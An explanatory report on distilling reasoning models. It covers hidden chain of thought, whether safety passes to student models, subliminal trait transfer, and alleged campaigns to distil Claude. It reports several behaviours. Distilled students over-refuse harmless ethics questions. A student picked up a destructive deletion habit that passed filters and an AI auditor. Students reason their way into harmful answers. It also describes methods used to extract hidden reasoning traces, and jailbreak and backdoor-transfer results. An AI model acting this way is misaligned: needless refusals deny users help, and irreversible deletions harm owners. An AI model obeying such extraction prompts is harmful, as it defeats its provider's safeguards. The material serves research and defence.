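A student model trains on text its teacher wrote, but when it solves a problem it has to continue from its own text. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains why this is a problem for long traces. If the teacher reasons in an unfamiliar style, the student departs slightly from it at each step. These departures add up until the student has to continue from a partial solution unlike any it saw in training. The paper therefore distinguishes between traces that are correct and traces that are "reachable", meaning that the student could plausibly have written each step itself.

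These errors can also build up more over longer traces. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) found that long reasoning chains and large thinking budgets noticeably lowered its students' scores, and that short to medium chains worked slightly better. By contrast, the s1 and OpenThoughts teams had both favoured questions that drew long responses. The best length probably depends on the student, and advice based on a 32-billion-parameter model may not suit a much smaller one.

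Students also copy bad habits. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models explored and verified more than their base models, but also overthought more and forgot earlier results more often. A student could therefore beat its base model on Game of 24, a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, but do worse on ordinary maths problems.

Gains on one kind of task don't necessarily carry over to another. Guha and colleagues set some tests aside until the end of their experiments, including multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. Their best student scored 10.2% on these questions, slightly below the 12.4% scored by the DeepSeek student it had easily beaten on AIME. Both scores are very low, as one would expect if traces about maths, code and science don't supply the expert knowledge such questions require.

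Agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions such as clicking through a website, are even further from this training data. Almost all of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were single exchanges, and the company warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained students on a teacher's recorded web sessions and tested them on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. Students trained on the actions and the full reasoning completed 41.5% of tasks. Those trained without the reasoning completed 33.6%, and those trained with each piece of reasoning cut off at 500 characters completed 31.0%, apparently because they had learned to stop reasoning partway through.

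Removing the reasoning reduced the student's performance far less in this experiment than it did in maths, probably because the actions already show what the teacher did at each step, as a worked solution would. If so, hiding a model's reasoning protects its skill as an agent less well than its skill in maths, since a customer has to see the actions to carry them out. The experiment covers only web tasks, and the result could differ for an agent that works on one problem for hours.

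### Why closed providers hide the reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, gave several reasons for showing users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. OpenAI wanted to monitor the chain for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. That works only if the model can write its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train the chain to follow its policies. It did not want to show users the unpolished result. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other developers from training on reasoning that OpenAI had paid to develop.

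Anthropic is now more restrictive. According to its documentation page *Thinking*, a separate model writes the summaries, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. On newer models, the API leaves out even the summary unless the customer asks for it. Customers still pay for all the hidden tokens. The page gives the purpose of summarising as "preventing misuse". *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's notice about later restrictions, describes large distillation campaigns that mainly target the model's thinking, and warns that the resulting systems can gain capabilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI's 2024 announcement did not include that argument.

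Hiding the traces does deprive a would-be distiller of valuable training material, as the results for answer-only students in the trace-rewriting experiments show. Summaries may be poor training material too. When the researchers in the web-agent study gave the teacher a larger thinking budget, its visible reasoning got no longer, and students trained on it completed only 24.4% of tasks, fewer than students that saw no reasoning. The researchers suspect that the teacher did more hidden thinking and wrote a more condensed version of it, though they did not test this directly.

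A student can still learn to reason without the original traces, as the students of GPT-5.6-Luna did from reconstructed reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) cites earlier research in which students did better with synthesised reasoning than with answers alone, and sometimes better than with the real traces, although results in coding were weaker. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports more limited success on a number puzzle. Training on reasoning inferred from the answers gave the best results when the model had 8 or 32 attempts, but other methods did slightly better when it had only one.

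Reconstructed reasoning can also make the student worse. A model that already knows the answer tends to state it early and then justify it, and its students learn to do the same. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by varying only whether the model could see the answer as it wrote. Students trained on reasoning written with the answer visible scored 16.2 points lower on a standard maths test. Changing the writing model's instructions recovered about two thirds of that loss, so a distiller can largely work around the problem.

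Hiding reasoning traces probably also gives less protection against distillation than it did in 2024, when few open models wrote long reasoning. A developer can now use traces from R1 or QwQ, whose licenses allow this, to teach a student model to check its work and backtrack. The developer can then query a closed model only for answers where the open teachers fail.

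## Does the teacher's safety training pass to the student?

System-level safeguards don't pass to the student, because they stay on the provider's servers. In DeepSeek's tests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) raised R1's share of unsafe replies from 25.2% to 85.9%. On DeepSeek's own service, where a separate "risk control system" also checks conversations, the rejection rate was 79.8%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the greater weakness of open models to the lack of such a system when people run them locally, and advises developers to add one. A student distilled from a closed model has the same weakness. Whoever runs it can add safeguards, but the teacher's provider can't make them do so.

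Safety training is harder to assess, because it affects what the teacher writes and some of that writing reaches the student.

### Refusals have to be in the training data

The student models of 2023 learned to refuse requests from examples of refusals in their training data. This is probably why training on ShareGPT conversations made LLaMA far more cautious, while training on programming exercises did not. Someone who wants a teacher's skill in maths or code has little reason to send it harmful requests, and can delete any refusals it returns, as Hartford did for the "uncensored" WizardLM.

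Even a deliberate attempt to copy refusals can fail. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, used a closed teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini. They collected its replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then fine-tuned three open-weight students on them. Each student already had safety training of its own. On a separate test of 3,150 harmful prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe replies to 3.1%. The students did worse after training than before, and also lost some ability at school maths:

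| Student | Unsafe replies before (%) | Unsafe replies after (%) | Maths before (%) | Maths after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 92.1 | 87.5 |

Repeated runs confirmed the safety loss for Gemma and Qwen, but the change for Llama was small enough to be chance.

The researchers attribute the safety loss partly to how o1-mini refuses. An AI judge classed 57.2% of its replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" replies, which engage carefully with a sensitive subject, for instance by discussing controversial history or steering an unsafe role-play towards something harmless. A small student may well learn to engage with such subjects without learning to do so carefully. Removing the boundary replies from the data reversed the safety loss in two of the three students, though their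 maths scores stayed lower. So a student can learn refusal from a closed teacher's text, but it seems to need simpler examples than a sophisticated teacher normally produces.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals the student already had

Most distillers start from an open-weight model, which may already refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning such a model could compromise its safety even when nobody intended harm (recounted in Kini, Reddy and colleagues, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, 2026). Researchers later found the same problem in distillation experiments.

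Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three small students on harmless instructions. Each student learned from reference answers and from the probabilities of a larger model in its own family. The researchers tried two ways of formatting the same data. One used the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's in a chat, and the other left them out. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two standard tests:

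| Student and test | Before | After, without chat markers | After, with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B: HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B: SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2B: HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2B: SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B: HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B: SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

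After training with chat markers, every student became easier to misuse on both tests. That format also improved the students' ordinary answers the most, so a distiller would have good reason to choose it. Measurements inside the models suggest that the training made their internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts less distinct.

The teacher's influence doesn't explain all of this. When Gemma learned from the reference answers alone, in the chat format, its SORRY-Bench figure rose to 53.2%, slightly higher than with the teacher's probabilities. Fine-tuning a model to help with harmless requests can apparently make it more helpful with harmful ones too, whoever wrote the answers.

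In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a Llama 3 student on only harmless answers from Meditron, an open medical model. The student ended up less safe than both its teacher and its starting model, giving unsafe replies to 86% of harmful medical prompts, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for Llama before training. The researchers used only 50 test prompts, which they wrote by hand, and Meditron was not very cautious itself, so the student had little caution to learn from it. The result still fits the pattern that training on harmless answers can pass on a skill without the refusals meant to go with it.

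### Safety tests of R1's students

DeepSeek's distilled models have had more safety testing than most, because anyone can download them and compare them with other versions of the same Qwen and Llama models. The results vary widely from test to test.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students at the telecoms company China Unicom. They compared each with an instruct version of a similar model, meaning one that its developer had trained to follow instructions. The benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, contains multiple-choice questions about risky content and open questions that a model should decline, all in Chinese. These are the averages, in per cent, including a third group of models that the researchers made by giving the students safety training:

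| Measure | Instruct versions | R1's students | Students after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised risky content | 76.2 | 74.0 | 83.1 |
| Refused risky questions | 60.7 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Replied responsibly | 55.6 | 50.7 | 65.9 |
| Replied harmfully | 5.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

On average, the students were slightly worse than the instruct versions on three measures and better on the fourth, but the results varied widely between models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student recognised risky content 81.9% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the instruct version, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama student improved from 69.2% to 76.5%. The instruct versions' rates of harmful replies ranged from 0% to 15.8%, and the students' from 0.9% to 7.1%. Training on the same 800,000 samples seems to have brought the models closer to the same level of safety, making the most cautious ones less safe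 and the least cautious ones safer.

Kini and colleagues found a much larger loss. They tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on HADES, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The safety score, which is the share of these attacks that failed, was 80% for the instruct models and 20% for the distilled ones. On other measures, the distilled models were sometimes better:

- Their average toxicity score was 20.3%, against 17.7% for instruct models.
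- They gave stereotyped replies to 10.5% of neutral prompts, against 4.9%.
- They refused 32.0% of harmless questions about ethics, against 0.5%.
- They leaked personal details in 49.7% of cases when the prompt included examples of leaking, against 96.5%.

A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily safer. These students often refused a harmless moral question but complied with a harmful request, so some of their refusals may be learned phrasing that has little to do with whether a request is dangerous.

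A likely reason the two studies differ is that HADES uses adversarial prompts, while the Chinese benchmark mostly uses direct questions. A student may refuse a plain request but comply with an adversarial one. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Whether DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused depended heavily on the opening sentence of its reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually over the trace. The paper suggests that distillation may be one cause, because a student that imitates traces can learn what deliberation looks like without learning to use it.

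The teacher also limits what these tests can show, because R1 itself had no extensive safety training and answered many unsafe prompts harmfully (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 2025). A closed teacher with stronger safety training might pass on more caution if the student's training data included the teacher's refusals. The o1-mini experiment comes closest to testing this, and it gives little reason to expect caution to transfer reliably.

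### Restoring refusals and the cost in ability

Further safety training can restore much of the caution a student has lost. China Unicom's safety training used about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with ordinary reasoning traces, because the team feared that safety data alone would damage reasoning. The retrained students did better than the instruct versions on all four measures. Across the retrained models, including R1 itself, changes in score ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1 on a standard maths test, and from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 5.0 on graduate-level science. Programming scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

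Much less data may be enough. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examines models that, after training on harmless reasoning problems, reason their way into answering requests they should refuse. One was s1.1-7B, a small Qwen student trained on 1,000 science and maths problems. The researchers retrained it after mixing samples from a set of 1,000 safety examples into its training data, and found that a minimal amount restored its refusals.

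The student's safety depends heavily on the choice of safety data. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several methods on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, using two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. After training on an earlier safety dataset called SafeChain, the student still complied with 45.2% of the StrongREJECT requests and 48.0% of the WildJailbreak requests. Another method, R2D, brought compliance down to 16.3% on StrongREJECT but left it at 65.0% on WildJailbreak, so a student that looks safe on one test may still do badly on another. With the paper's own method, which trains the model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning, compliance was 5.4% on StrongREJECT and 18.8% on WildJailbreak.

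The effect of safety training on reasoning also depends on which model generated the safety data. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student improved its safety result by 25.3% after training on safety data generated by Qwen3-8B, a model from another family. But in every pairing, training on another family's data noticeably reduced reasoning ability. Models trained on safety examples they had generated themselves kept their core reasoning ability.

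These repairs cost little compared with training the original model, so a responsible distiller can make a student refuse harmful requests without much difficulty. But a closed provider can't rely on these repairs, because whoever trains the student decides whether to make them.

### Subliminal learning

In the cases described so far, the student learned caution only when its training text showed it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

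*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then give it an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked, the student names "cat" as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

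Cloud and colleagues found this effect with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In an open Qwen model, preferences for only four of the animals they tried (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix) passed from teacher to student. Nief and colleagues later found the effect for more animals, including wolf and eagle.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that a skill can pass this way too. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters in words, then collected its answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions. They trained another copy of the original model on those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 points. In a variant that trained fewer parts of the model, accuracy rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8%.

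Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, suppose that learning to love cats moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Its output on any given prompt then changes by about Jd, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. The student starts from the teacher's original weights and takes a training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step is proportional to JᵀJd. Its dot product with d, which measures how far the two changes point the same way, is proportional to |Jd|², which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them.

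If the student starts from a different base model, it has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to cats. The two factors no longer combine into a square, so the student isn't guaranteed to move towards loving cats.

### What happens between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found that passing traits through numbers mostly required the teacher and student to share a base model, and several later experiments support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer, and found no transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, a Nemotron student trained on the answers of a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters counted them correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.8% before training.

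The condition isn't absolute, since a trait can pass weakly between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million lists of numbers. After training on the lists, a Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

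Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied the condition more systematically, using small open models whose makers had released versions with different starting weights or different training data. They counted the students whose preference for the chosen animal ended up stronger than that of every control student, then measured the gain among those students:

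| How the Pythia teacher and student differed | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these results were statistically significant, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base, but without one the effect was usually tiny. Most of the models had only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different models also tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability, which a distiller would want to avoid.

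Access to the teacher's probabilities changes the result. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for text the students wrote, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In the closest comparisons, sharing a base model with the teacher gave students no consistent advantage. Much of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, even though the text never mentioned animals. A customer of a closed model normally can't train this way, because it requires the provider to score text the student wrote.

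Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that saves computation by training only a small add-on. It also weakened or vanished when they tested the student with a different system prompt (the standing instruction given to a model) from the one used in training. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they updated all the weights of a small Pythia model.

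Two experiments tested traits more closely related to safety than animal preferences are. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, researchers weakened the safety of two teachers by altering their internal activity, and part of that weakness passed to students trained only on harmless data. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared. This behaviour passed only weakly to students trained on the teachers' text, and substantially more strongly to students trained on the teachers' output probabilities.

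Distillation that a provider forbids typically uses only text from the closed teacher to train a student built on another developer's open base model. The provider can't expect its model's good dispositions to pass to such a student through text that doesn't express them. Hidden flaws probably won't transfer strongly either. The main exception would be a closed model built on an open base, since a distiller could start from the same one. Ordinary prose may also transmit more of a teacher's traits than number sequences do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites a 2026 study by Draganov and colleagues in which training on natural language passed a trait between model families.

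### An unsafe habit that survived filtering

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a trait with practical consequences, a tendency to delete things. They created a teacher model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response, such as dealing with an account that posted spam. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as reading files and generating reports.

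A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including "remov", "wipe" and "clean". This left between 64 and 245 plans, depending on the training run. A fresh copy of the same Llama model then trained on the remaining plans.

The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the terms of service. The student could delete, archive, suspend or ask for a review. The original Llama's first choice was a destructive action 1.2% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the student.

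Part of that increase came from the teacher's very short plans rather than its habit. Training on those plans taught the student to commit to one action immediately. To measure this effect, the researchers trained another teacher on the same tasks in the same format, with a reversible action in place of each deletion. Its student chose destructive actions 6.9% of the time.

A further test let the agent investigate before acting and carried out its actions in a simulated environment. The biased student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the control student. The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. When a task forbade deletion, the deletion rate was at most 3% of trials for nearly all of them.

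The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% on the ambiguous tasks, and the first, smaller evaluation had suggested larger effects.

A second AI model checked the 1,200 plans from three runs for any hint of destruction and removed only one, and transfer did not fall. The remaining plans chose milder actions than the control teacher's plans did, so a student that copied only the visible choices should have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the habit. The filter may have introduced a signal by removing plans for some tasks more often than for others. But heavy filtering wasn't necessary, because the habit also passed between larger models whose plans mostly survived the filter.

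The evidence is weaker for a student from another model family. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destructive actions 25.5% of the time, up 9.3 points from 16.2%. But a Llama student's rate rose 15.2 points when its teacher had been trained on random harmless tasks. There was no similar control for Qwen, so the increase may come from the style of the plans.

### What a check on each answer leaves open

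Dang and colleagues' filter and auditor both judged one plan at a time, as a provider's classifiers typically judge one conversation at a time. If a provider releases only answers that an accurate classifier rates below some level of harm, that limits the harm someone could do with any single answer. It doesn't limit the harm that a student trained on those answers makes possible, because the student learns from the whole set and can apply what it learned to new requests.

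The s1 experiment is a harmless example of the same pattern. No single reasoning trace would have noticeably improved the student's score on competition maths, but training on a thousand nearly doubled it. A dangerous skill may depend on ordinary knowledge and working habits with many legitimate uses, and there is no reason for a classifier to block answers that teach only those.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training open models on harmless answers from a safeguarded model recovered about 40% of the gap on a test of harmful chemistry. Even if a provider is right that its classifiers block every dangerous answer, the answers they let through could still teach another model to give dangerous ones.

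## What is known about the large-scale distillation of closed models since 2024?

Academic researchers usually publish what they trained their student models on, but commercial developers rarely do. Most public evidence about large-scale distillation therefore comes from the companies whose closed models served as teachers and from the US government. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has complained of distillation campaigns since early 2025 and that Google published a tracker of them in 2026. Anthropic's accounts are unusually detailed and include counts for individual developers.

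### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, the developers went through proxy services, which resell access and spread requests over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

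MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis and images, and the company later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had only 150,000 exchanges, but they were varied. In some, it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and in others it had Claude grade answers against a rubric for use in reinforcement learning.

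A second accusation followed in June, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

Anthropic's September report then named seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers. All of these are minimums:

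| Developer | February count | September count | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

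The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. The two figures for Alibaba are hard to compare. The count in the June letter works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, Alibaba must have averaged about 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July to reach the later total, not far below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after Anthropic detected it, or Anthropic later traced older traffic it had missed, and both are plausible. Anthropic writes that when it banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

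Some of the exchanges were not training examples. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to build its own research infrastructure. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over one ten-day period, presented the replies as coming from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who used coding tools.

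Passing users' requests to another provider's model without telling them undermines that provider's account checks, because it can't vet people who don't know they are using its model. In one case, someone Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military loaded surveillance data about one person into what appeared to be Kimi, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude.

### How hidden reasoning got out

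The September report describes several ways around Anthropic's practice of returning only summaries of Claude's reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning inside marked sections of the visible reply. Another developer told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. A third developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the developer used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

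Moonshot and DeepSeek targeted Claude's stored reasoning traces directly. With each reply, Claude's API returns a reference code that lets the service look up the hidden reasoning later in the conversation. The two companies saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full trace. Anthropic has since added defences against these methods, but the episodes suggest that for part of 2026 a determined distiller could obtain the hidden traces without having to reconstruct them.

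A developer can also train on Claude's answers without querying Claude itself. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to its parent. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Vicuna's developers had similarly used other people's ChatGPT conversations in 2023, but those users had shared them willingly on ShareGPT. A provider that counts suspicious requests on its own service will miss some of this trade.

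### The US agencies and the Chinese papers

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, not just a supplement to it.

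Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate several AI agents.

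In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

Papers like these are good evidence because the people who did the training described it themselves and had no reason to make it up. But the projects they describe were open and fairly small. A set of 10,750 examples is less than a thousandth the size of MiniMax's alleged campaign, and none of the papers that Reuters describes involves fake accounts on that scale. The government documents also don't confirm the official involvement that the advisory suggests. They encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but they don't tell companies to distil American models.

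### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June and did not answer its questions about the November review. A Moonshot employee replied to a specific accusation about Kimi K3, the company's July 2026 model.

Chinese officials have said more about the allegations. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" and urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations. In a statement carried by Xinhua (*商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告*, 2026), the Commerce Ministry argued that the allegations had no basis in fact or law. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and pointed out that American developers' own reports disclose extensive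 distillation of Chinese models. It also objected to the broad regional restrictions in some American companies' user agreements.

The charge of double standards has some merit against anyone who considers distillation wrong in itself, but less against Anthropic's complaint, which is about permission and fake accounts. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows others to train on its outputs, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

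The Chinese position was a little softer in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique but said it was open to acting where conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. It made no concrete commitments.

### What the accusers stood to gain

Anthropic had reasons to publicise the campaigns. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it has consistently supported US export controls on advanced chips. In February it argued that much of China's rapid progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and so isn't evidence that the controls don't work. It added that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, which would make the campaigns an argument for tighter controls. After the June letter, its head of policy asked Congress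 to respond with export controls on computing power.

The accusations also carried a commercial risk. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the finance scholar Jay Ritter suggested that they might make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt that it could keep its lead and profits. He thought the second effect would probably dominate. If he is right, a company that wanted only to impress investors might not have made the accusations.

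Many readers of the February post were unsympathetic for another reason. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the reaction and notes that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. That may make the complaint hypocritical, but it does not affect whether the exchanges happened.

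The two governments also have interests. The advisory came out shortly before planned talks between their presidents, during a dispute over chips.

### How strong is the attribution?

Anthropic matched accounts to companies through network addresses, payment methods and technical details of the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Perhaps the best case is MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic caught while it was running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch. An ordinary customer might also switch that quickly, but is unlikely to do so across a large network of accounts all sending similar prompts.

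Shared infrastructure makes it harder to tell which company sent a request. Anthropic found traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in one of the account pools it linked to Alibaba. An account in a proxy network may carry requests from several developers and from many people with no connection to any of them, so the number of exchanges attributed to one company depends on how well Anthropic sorted the requests.

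It is even harder to know what happened to the answers, because a provider sees only requests and replies, while training takes place on someone else's computers. Sometimes the provider has direct evidence of training. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. In other cases, the provider has to infer training from the form of the requests, and outsiders can't check the logs. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a US think tank that wants tougher defences against distillation, describes the numbers from February and June as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

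The joint advisory is weaker on this point because its passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without explaining how the agencies know. Some of the dates are also wrong, or at least badly muddled. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which are both on the list, came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September.

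The mismatch with R1 is larger. DeepSeek released the original R1 on 20 January 2025. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out in February, and the Gemini and Grok models came later. Of the listed models, only the older GPT-4 models could have contributed to the original R1, and they didn't write long reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1 did write them and had been out for four months, but it isn't on the list.

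DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have made the innocent mistake of merging them with the originals and stating the period too narrowly. The advisory's claim could then be true of the later versions, but it would still be little evidence that the original R1's breakthrough in reasoning came from a closed American model.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone train on its outputs, so doing so would not be the kind of violation the advisory describes.

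### When a model calls itself Claude

Users often notice Chinese models introducing themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, and many take this as proof of distillation. Kimi K3 called itself Claude 15% of the time, according to ignacyr's personal blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*.

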